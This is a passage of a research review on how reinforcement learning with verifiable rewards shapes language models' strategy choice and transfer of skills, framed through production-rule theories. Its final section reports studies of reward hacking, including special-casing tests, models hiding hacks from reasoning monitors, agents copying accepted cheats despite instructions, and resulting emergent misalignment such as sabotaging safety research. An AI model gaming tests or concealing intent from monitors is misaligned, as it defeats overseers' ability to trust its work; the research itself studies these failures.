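The trained model used fewer tokens on the hard competition problems and more on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems. A model that overthinks easy problems and underthinks hard ones should need the opposite change, so difficulty alone does not predict which error a model makes. It is also unclear how much the choice of mode contributed. DeepScaleR-Preview, another model trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point and on the same collection of problems, did about as well on both tests without the special reward. Its responses were shorter on the competition problems and longer on the easy ones.

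### Recovering coverage by changing the first token

If training suppresses alternative strategies without erasing them, varying the first token should bring some of them back. For two models fine-tuned on mathematics solutions, Nguyen and colleagues found the eight most likely first tokens for each problem and chose among them at random. Late in training, this gave much higher pass@k than ordinary sampling, while pass@1 stayed close to its best level.

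Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, so the researchers compared the two methods. These are the scores for pass@8:

| Model | Passes through the examples | Varied first token | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 73% | 62% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| EvoLM-1B | 1 | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| EvoLM-1B | 8 | 48% | 46% | 42% |

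Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the first token matters in a way that extra randomness does not. Their numbers support this mainly for the early stages, when high temperatures badly damaged the answers. By the eighth pass, when the problem was lost coverage, varying the first token was only 1 or 2 points better than a temperature of 1.3, and at pass@64 the two were within a point of each other. The results show that the models could still produce the missing solutions, but they are weaker evidence that a choice at the first token had suppressed them.

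### How easy problems set the strategy for others

Irrelevant cues can mislead a model even when its training data contain no imitation. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, which reported the shift from code to language during RLVR, traces the shift to interference between problems. When training updates the model on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

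η · K · A

Here η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of answer y. K measures how much a weight update that favors y also favors y′. If K is zero, the two problems do not affect each other. If K is large and positive, a success with prose on one problem makes prose more likely on the other, whether or not prose works there.

In the experiments, the influence of each update on other problems grew during training, and the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written fell. Problems that the base model could already solve contributed most of the successes, so the strategies that worked on them spread. Prose was more accurate than code on the training problems, and it spread to Minerva, the benchmark where code had worked better. The damage there appeared in coverage and not in single attempts:

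| Model on Minerva | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 16.8% | 70.7% |
| After RLVR | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| After SELF | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| After RLVR | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| After SELF | 30.4% | 71.7% |

SELF, the proposed remedy, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and penalizes forgetting the base model's solutions. It kept most of the gain in pass@1 and recovered some or all of the lost coverage. Because SELF makes both changes at once, the table does not isolate the benefit of excluding easy problems.

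Reward alone may do little to teach a model an exception. Suppose prose solves 60 percent of common problems and code solves 50 percent, while on the rarer tenth of problems, prose solves 20 percent and code solves 40 percent. Using prose everywhere gives 56 percent accuracy, and using code everywhere gives 49 percent. Learning to switch from prose to code on the rare problems adds only 2 points, so a model can get most of the available reward by always using prose. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model learned to match its strategy to the problem, but there the two kinds of problem were easy to tell apart and the wrong strategy was hardly better than guessing.

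The Minerva results do not establish that the loss of code solutions caused the fall in coverage. Starting the trained model's answers with a line of Python would help settle the question. If coverage recovered, the model would have kept the ability to solve problems with code but stopped choosing that strategy.

### When the choice does follow the problem

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, found that models changed strategy in a way that suited the problem. Each problem lists several on-off variables and the results of some trials. The model has to find the two variables that determine the result through a known logical function. It can use permutation, which tests one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or elimination, which goes through the trials and discards the pairs that each one rules out.

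The researchers generated 3,000 problems with 3 to 16 variables, giving 3 to 120 possible pairs. They tested DeepSeek R1, a Qwen3 reasoning model, and a related model for each that had not been trained to reason in this way. The models mostly used permutation with three variables and shifted toward elimination as the number grew.

The shift also depended on the logical function. Suppose there are 16 variables, half of them on in a given trial. If the function is AND, which requires both variables in a pair to be on, a positive result rules out the eight variables that are off and leaves 28 possible pairs. If it is XOR, which requires exactly one of the two to be on, a positive result leaves 64 pairs and doesn't rule out any variable, so elimination means tracking a long list of pairs. The DeepSeek models used elimination less for XOR and its opposite, XNOR, than for other functions, and the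 Qwen models hardly used it for those two.

Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sensible tradeoff between effort and benefit that emerged without any reward for saving effort. The pattern is real but loose, as a statistical model based on the number of pairs and trials had a pseudo-R² of 0.16 (0 means no better than a constant guess, and values near 1 mean almost perfect prediction). Another language model labeled the strategies, and its labels matched human labels 86 percent of the time on a sample of 100. The models without the extra reasoning training also shifted, so RLVR for reasoning cannot be the only source of the behavior. That training mattered more for execution. The reasoning models stayed accurate on XOR problems as the number of variables grew, while the others got worse.

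The models may also have relied on surface cues that happened to be good ones. The number of variables and the logical function are both visible in the problem, so a model could have learned from its training text to use elimination for long lists and check pairs for XOR, without estimating how much work either strategy would save. Adding variables that the problem marks as irrelevant would help separate these explanations, because they lengthen the list without adding pairs to check. A model that responds to length would shift toward elimination, while one that responds to the remaining work would behave as if the extra variables were absent.

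This would also reconcile the two sets of findings, since both fit a chooser that learns conditions from whatever information is easily available when it chooses. That information is relevant to the choice in the problems with on-off variables, but in the forward graph problems the relevant information takes ten steps to work out, so the order of the equations influences the choice instead. Writing out the chain first makes the relevant information available, and the choice improves.

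The studies also differ in model size, since Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and R1 and the Qwen3 model are many times larger. If size explains the difference in results, R1 should choose the right style for both sums in base 7 and questions about capitals, and changing its first word should matter less. If the results depend instead on whether a good cue is available, R1 should also choose badly when finding the relevant information takes several steps and it has to commit before working through them.

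## Transfer: what training on the Countdown game taught two models

Transfer is the effect of practicing one task on performance at another. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that a skill carries over to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share elements. John Anderson notes in *Transfer of Skills among Programming Languages* that Thorndike left the nature of those elements vague. In 1989 Mark Singley and Anderson published a theory in which the elements are production rules, and transfer depends on the proportion of rules the two tasks share.

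### Shared rules and smaller shared parts

Suppose someone who knows one text editor starts learning another that takes 40 rules to use. If 30 of those rules already worked in the old editor, the theory predicts that the learner only has to learn the other 10, a quarter of what a beginner would.

Singley and Anderson taught people three text editors in different orders. According to a report from the US National Academies, they wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in all three programs, which shared some of the rules. Such a list is most useful when researchers write it before they observe transfer, because inferring what the tasks had in common from the transfer itself is circular. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) tested a production-system model's predictions of training time on two full-screen editors that differed only in whether the command came before or after the thing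 it acted on. The results agreed with the predictions.

The theory also predicts little transfer between some skills that look closely related. Predicting what a line of LISP code will do takes different rules from writing a line to do a given task. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite a 1988 experiment in which people were much better at whichever of the two skills they had practiced. A 1995 experiment found the same difference, but practicing one skill also helped somewhat with the other, which is more transfer than the theory allows if the two skills share no rules.

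In 2013 Niels Taatgen proposed a theory that breaks each rule into smaller elements called PRIMs, which are basic steps such as comparing two pieces of information or copying one to another place. Practice joins these steps into larger units that don't refer to any particular task, so two tasks can share units even if they have no complete rules in common. The theory fits the amount of transfer between text editors better than counting identical rules does. It also offers an explanation of why practice at switching between tasks can improve working memory, although the two kinds of task look nothing alike. Taatgen extends the theory to general strategies for controlling one's own thinking, which people may learn in one task and use in another. Checking a result and backtracking could be strategies of this kind.

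### Four moves in a number game

The full version of Countdown, the game of reaching a target number, also allows multiplication and division. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this version. Both have about 3 billion parameters and started with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

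To find out why, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four moves in the answers. On the puzzle above, they might look like this:

- Verification: compute 30 + 4 − 3, get 31, and note that it misses the target.
- Backtracking: give up on adding and subtracting, and try multiplication.
- Subgoal setting: decide to make 8 first.
- Backward chaining: start from 32, notice that it equals 8 × 4, and look for a way to make 8 from the other numbers.

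Qwen made all four moves more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. Around step 30 of training, its answers grew longer and more accurate, and it verified and backtracked more often. Llama rarely made these moves at any stage. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the four moves more often than the small one, but still seldom backtracked.

In production-rule terms, a move that a model never makes is missing from its conflict set, so reward cannot raise its utility. Reward has almost as little effect on a very rare move, because the model seldom tries it. Each training step used 256 puzzles with 4 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. At that rate, a model tries a move that appears in one attempt in ten about 100 times per step. It tries a move that appears in one attempt in 10,000 only about 25 times in the whole run, and only the tries that end in a right answer raise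 the move's utility.

### Adding moves before training

Gandhi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding moves to Llama's repertoire. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles using specified moves, then trained Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

Longer answers alone did not produce this gain. Llama reached about 30 to 35 percent when the training examples contained no reasoning, or filler of the same length as the real solutions. Training on examples with empty reasoning also made Qwen stop using the moves it had used before.

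Another version of the examples used the same moves but always ended in a wrong answer, and Llama improved just as much with these. Since they all failed, the examples could not have shown which moves lead to success. They made the moves available, and reinforcement learning could then select among them. However, a failed solution can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible attempts, so the examples may also have made Llama better at searching.

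After Llama had seen examples of all four moves, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But when the examples had combined backtracking with only subgoal setting, or with only backward chaining, the second move persisted through training. The value of a move therefore seems to depend on which other moves are available, as one would expect if moves compete.

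The examples and the test puzzles both came from Countdown, so these results provide little evidence about transfer between tasks. The researchers also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four moves, followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown. It then performed comparably to Qwen, while a version trained on text with few of the moves improved only a little. This resembles transfer in Taatgen's theory, since the web text and Countdown shared moves but little content. A larger Qwen model had rewritten the text for both versions, so both were partly imitating Qwen, and exposure to Qwen's writing alone cannot explain the difference between them.

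### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reward can only strengthen what a model already tries, RLVR might never take a model beyond what it could do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with their RL-trained versions over many attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on problems it had not seen:

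| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the early gain in pass@1 carried over to new problems. But between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones, while coverage kept falling on both.

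On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version that other researchers had trained solved 19, all among those 23. Guessing could inflate such counts, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them. They also used programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. In a sample of 51 problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20. Distillation, by contrast, raised a model's scores at every number of attempts.

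Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but leave open whether much longer training could do more than this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge in their experiments. However, they cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, as a case where new abilities appear to emerge from prolonged reinforcement learning on challenging problems.

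### How better choices can produce a new skill

In a production system, both sides could be partly right. Anderson (1985) proposed that people first solve problems in a new area with general methods, then compile new rules from those solutions. If reward makes one ACT-R rule follow another more often, there are more chances for production compilation to merge them, so a change in preference also affects which new rules the system acquires.

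Better choices can let a model solve harder problems even without compilation. Suppose a problem takes five moves, and a model chooses the right one 10 percent of the time at each step and always carries it out correctly. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.3 percent. It solves two-move problems of the same kind once in 100 attempts, which is frequent enough for RLVR to reinforce the right choices. If training on those problems raises the chance of each right choice to 90 percent, and the preference carries over to longer problems, the model will solve the five-move problem 59 percent of the time. A test with 256 attempts would then show a new ability, even though the model could already carry out every move correctly before training.

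Qwen also showed signs of something like compilation, in which a new rule skips an intermediate step. Early in training, it would remark, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it mostly tried one combination after another without commenting on each, though it may still have compared each result with the target internally.

### Combining known skills

Several experiments give a model separate skills and then use reinforcement learning to train it to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings of letters. One might reverse a string and another might double each letter. The model already knew the individual functions, and reinforcement learning enabled it to apply one to the output of another in combinations it had not seen, and then in longer chains than any in training. The ability also transferred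 to a different task without practice at combining skills there, when the model knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict text from the same data produced none of these results. The conference version compares the process to human skill acquisition and cites Anderson's 1982 account of it.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* uses a task even closer to a production system. Its problems involve rewriting strings of symbols, as in Post's original systems, and the researchers could check every rewrite. They first trained a network on basic rewrites, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The network learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before the reward training, even when it was given many more attempts then.

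Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar effect in Countdown. They removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or extended it. The base models could write expressions of this form, but very rarely did so when a puzzle required it, even when they were sampled 512 times as often as in training. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing form where it was needed. The model seems to have learned more about when to use the form than about how to write it.

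Some forms of expression remained hard. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to decide to divide A before working out the divisor. When the model's final answer divided one number by an expression with three numbers, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when it divided one pair of numbers by another. The forward solutions in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments caused similar trouble, because the model had to choose a path before working out where it led.

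Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if the model had trained on the parts only separately. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that large gains on separate mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems combining them, and that accuracy was near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

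Practice at combining skills seems to matter more than practice at the individual skills. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on four-function chains by 10 points, to 14.8 percent, while training on three-function chains raised it much more. Training only on chains also improved performance on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to training raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model.

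These findings are consistent if combining is itself a move, one that training rewards on problems with as few as two parts but never in separate practice. This could also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model needed examples of chains. Fine-tuning on single problems in a fixed format may have made chained solutions so unlikely that reinforcement learning had none to strengthen. One could test this by counting the chained attempts that their model and Yuan and colleagues' model make before reinforcement learning.

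### Skills and preferences can transfer separately

The shared-rules theory treats transfer as a single quantity. In ACT-R, however, a rule's conditions and action are separate from its utility, which suggests different predictions for skill and preference:

| | Skill at a strategy | Preference for a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Should transfer when | The new task requires the same operations | The new task presents the same cues |
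| Effect if the strategy suits the new task badly | None, unless the model chooses it | Lower accuracy |
| How to measure it | Make the model use the strategy and count right answers | Let the model choose and count how often it uses the strategy |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results with forward and backward reasoning contain a good test, although they did not design it as one. It comes from the models that they trained by RLVR on short problems only and tested on long ones:

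| Strategies the model knew | Problem type | Before RLVR | After RLVR on short problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% |

The models with one strategy got worse at the long problems, so practice on short ones had not made them more skilled at long ones. The model with both strategies improved because it had learned which one to use. On evaluation problems it did as well as the model that could only reason forward. Its preference transferred to longer problems, presumably because problems of any length have the same cue, which is whether the starting number is given or must be found.

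*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports a preference that failed to transfer. The model is given the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and has to find inputs that produce that output. It can work backward through the code (derivation) or guess whole strings and test them (enumeration). For a six-digit string, working out one digit cuts the candidates from a million to 100,000, while rejecting one guess leaves 999,999.

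Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18 functions. In each problem, the model had to find two inputs for an output of four to six digits. On similar problems with six new functions, it was right about 90 percent of the time and used derivation in 85 percent of its answers. They then tested it on longer outputs, longer outputs with more inputs to find, and functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs. The model used derivation in less than half of its answers on all three tests, and its accuracy fell to 6 percent on the third. In most failures, it kept enumerating until it ran out of space.

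The remedy was to give half of the training problems a single correct input. These problems were less like the test problems, which asked for several inputs, but training on them almost doubled the use of derivation on the harder tests and greatly improved accuracy. Pang and Wang's explanation is that having only one right answer widens derivation's advantage over guessing, so the rewards for the two strategies differ more. Cutting the maximum answer length from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens also made derivation more common, as ACT-R's utility would predict, since a slow strategy is worth less when time is short.

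When three-quarters of the training problems had a single answer, the model used derivation even more than it did after training on an even mix, but it was less accurate. It made more mistakes in its derivations, such as in modular arithmetic, and had less training in finding several answers.

The original model may have based its choice of strategy on superficial features of the problem. A simple classifier could predict that choice better than chance from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning, even after controlling for the problem's function and test set. For the model with mixed training, a classifier could do this only after the model had gone through the function's code. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that mixed training tied the choice to more relevant information.

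Pang and Wang also tested both models on six mathematics benchmarks. The model with mixed training averaged 39.8 percent, compared with 35.9 for the original RL-trained model and 35.1 for the model before reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that a preference for structured reasoning transferred to mathematics. The evidence is weak because just six problems, three on AIME 2025 and three on another competition, account for almost three-quarters of the gap between the two trained models.

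### From one domain to another

The amount of transfer also depends on the domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models on one domain at a time and found mathematics, the usual choice for RLVR, among the least transferable. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Their accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 83 to 88 percent after reinforcement learning, but was 82 percent after imitation alone. These scores combine skill and preference, so we can't tell from them which one transferred.

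Other results point more directly to preferences. In *Gym-V* (2026), a model trained on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, did worse than an untrained model at 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles. The researchers attribute this to cautious navigation habits that do not suit 2048. *Vero* (2026) found that models trained to caption images used different strategies from models trained to read charts, and recommends training on many domains together.

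Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tracked individual moves from one domain to another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first by imitation of a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. A classifier counted moves in its answers, including hypothesizing, which means making a tentative claim to test:

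| Stage | pass@1 | pass@32 | Hypothesizing, per answer | Backtracking, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% | Almost none | Almost none |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 0.6 | 0.08 |

Imitation training on puzzles gave the model new moves, which it then used in mathematics, much as the examples did for Llama. Reinforcement learning on puzzles cut both hypothesizing and backtracking in puzzles by at least 95 percent. In mathematics they fell by 70 and 80 percent, although the model had never been penalized for them there. It instead wrote longer runs of calculating and checking. This is strong evidence that a preference can transfer between domains with little content in common.

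Coverage still rose during reinforcement learning, from 23 to 29 problems, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret this as new ability, but the gain is only six problems. The model had also just learned new moves by imitation, so reinforcement learning may have had more moves left to combine than it would in a base model.

To keep the model from losing these moves, the researchers adjusted the reward for each correct answer by up to 0.2, favoring answers that the model would have been less likely to write before reinforcement learning. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesizing recovered to about 60 percent of its earlier rate, and pass@32 reached 36 percent, seven points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. That improvement is uncertain. Sixteen problems were solved only with the adjusted reward and nine only without it,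 and if the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. The restored moves also explain little of the gain directly, because only 3 of the 24 correct answers to those 16 problems contained one of the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for.

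## Shortcuts: a penalty that changed what a model reported

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts lists, then tests the function on a single list. The model can write code that sorts any list, or code that recognizes the test list and returns the expected answer. Both versions pass the test and earn the same reward.

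In production-rule terms, the shortcut and honest work are competing strategies, and the model favors the shortcut where its utility is higher. If honest work passes half the time on hard problems and the shortcut passes 90 percent of the time, a reward of 10 for passing gives them utilities of 5 and 9. On easy problems, where honest work nearly always passes, the shortcut has little or no advantage. RLVR could therefore teach a model to take shortcuts on hard problems even if its programming skill never changed.

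### Fewer mentions and more shortcuts

The obvious response is to penalize shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

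- Features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common.
- Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Anyone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen.

The figures measure different things, so they can be combined only roughly. If hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. Mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of about a tenth, which is far smaller than the 61 percent drop in terms. The model may have written less about the hacks it still mentioned, or described them in other words.

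In a comparable run where the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it unlikely that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts simply because practice had made them routine, as may have happened with Qwen's comments in the Countdown experiment. Because the comparison covers only mentions, it does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which the ordinary reward for passing could explain.

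### Two rules and one penalty

Two choices are enough to explain the result. The model first chooses between honest work and the shortcut. If it takes the shortcut, it then chooses whether to mention it.

Suppose the penalty subtracts 6 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. With the rewards in the earlier example, a mentioned shortcut is now worth 3 and an unmentioned one is still worth 9. Honest work is worth 5, so it beats the first and loses to the second. If the model mentions a share m of its shortcuts, the average value of taking one is

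9 − 6m

When m is 89 percent, a shortcut is worth about 3.7, so training at first favors honest work. But training also makes mentions rarer, and once m drops below two-thirds, the shortcut is again worth more than honest work. The penalty could therefore appear to work early in training and fail later. The outcome depends on whether the model learns faster to avoid shortcuts or to stop mentioning them. A model that gave up shortcuts quickly would have few chances to learn to leave them out of its reasoning.

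The common version of RLVR gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which can make this worse. An attempt that passes by using an unmentioned shortcut gets a higher reward than the average for its group, so the update also reinforces the tokens that carried out the shortcut.

In the example, mentioning a shortcut is separate from taking it, but a model may need to work out a complicated shortcut in writing. A penalty on mentioning shortcuts would then also make complicated ones harder to take. Google's results suggest that the model could take at least some shortcuts without mentioning them.

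*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites two other experiments with similar results. In the first, from 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could detect hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the model kept hacking but its reasoning concealed the intent. Google leaves reasoning out of its penalties to avoid this kind of problem, and Dragan and Popa gave the accidental run as an example. That may not be enough. In the second experiment, from 2026, concealment arose even though the penalty applied only to the model's final actions. This may be because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other.

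Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model chose a shortcut than that it didn't. If a model writes that it will special-case a test and then does so, the text is good evidence that it chose a shortcut. A model that writes nothing of the kind may have worked honestly, or it may have learned a preference against mentioning what it did, and we can tell which only by examining its solution.

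### One accepted cheat

In Vaid's own experiments, agents changed their behavior without any training. An agent is a copy of a language model that can read files, write code and run tests. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, fixing the designs and analyses in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed and an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the problem.

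Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which a program labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record held only honest work.

That comparison has a weakness. The cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem, so accepted cheats may have appeared mainly on problems where cheating was easy. In later experiments Vaid planted cheats in the record and varied what the agents saw with them. These results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

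| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning about the faulty test | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

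Among other models, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Preference, method or permission

Two results suggest that the change in cheating came at least partly from agents' choices rather than their skill. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so none of them learned to program better, though an example in the record could have shown them how to cheat. However, 44 percent cheated after reading one sentence about acceptance, with no cheat to copy, so many already knew how. The note about the audit also cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent, although the agents saw the same code. The note contained nothing about how to write a cheat, so it must have affected whether agents chose to.

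The example still mattered. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic labels marked as rejected, so acceptance cannot explain why they copied it.

Agents may also have learned from the record which strategy was more likely to succeed. When they saw six honest teammates fail, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. These agents had no cheat to copy, but the failures were evidence that honest work would not pass. In ACT-R, this would be represented as a lower utility for honest work, although the agents got the evidence from reading the record instead of from their own rewards.

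Some agents may have misunderstood the task, taking accepted code as evidence of what the problem required. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. Misunderstanding could therefore explain part of the effect in gpt-4.1, but probably little of it in gpt-5.6-luna.

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. In their written reasoning, agents often cited acceptance as their reason for copying, with remarks such as "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable." But written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a choice, so Vaid considers the experiments with labels stronger evidence.

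Strictly speaking, the agents' selection policy did not change either, because it is a property of the weights. The record changed the context the policy responded to. In a production system, this would be like adding a fact to working memory so that a different rule matches, without updating any utilities.

The tendency to cheat carried over mainly while the earlier exchange was still in the agent's context, which supports this reading. Vaid gave agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if its record had been empty. Cheating also spread through networks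 of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the networks moved to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A shared library can keep such examples available for longer. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques also found fraudulent proofs. If developers later trained a model on such a library, the model's weights would change and the effect might last, a question Vaid leaves open.

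### The instructions under which a model learns to hack

Anthropic studied lasting effects of this kind in 2025. Its main finding, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, was that models that learned to hack in the company's own training environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026) add in *Shallow Beliefs* that the misbehavior included sabotaging safety research, and that the most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was changing the training prompt to describe hacking as acceptable. With that change, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned.

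Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems with faulty tests. As the models learned to hack, they scored higher on tests of misalignment. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role. Models that never learned to hack did not show this increase. When the training prompt stated that hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case, the models learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to hack.

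Framing a colleague uses none of the operations involved in fooling a programming test, so the shared-rules theory of transfer would predict that little skill carries over. A preference seems to have spread instead, and the condition attached to it may explain how far it spread. Without the special instruction, the model could learn a broad rule, such as "if breaking a rule raises the reward, break it." With the instruction, it could learn "if the prompt permits hacking, hack." Both rules earn the same reward on every training problem and lead to different behavior only outside training. Luchins's students similarly learned a method for three jars that failed only when the problems changed.

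The instruction does not always work. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

Training by imitation shows more clearly that a model can acquire a skill without the accompanying preference. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a test. In some versions, they added an instruction asking for such code to each training prompt. Under ordinary prompts, these models hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, they wrote more correct solutions than the model had before training, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the examples still taught Python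 syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well.

The same method reduced a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews in which those that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. When the training included an instruction describing this pattern, the model relied on the pattern less after they reversed it.

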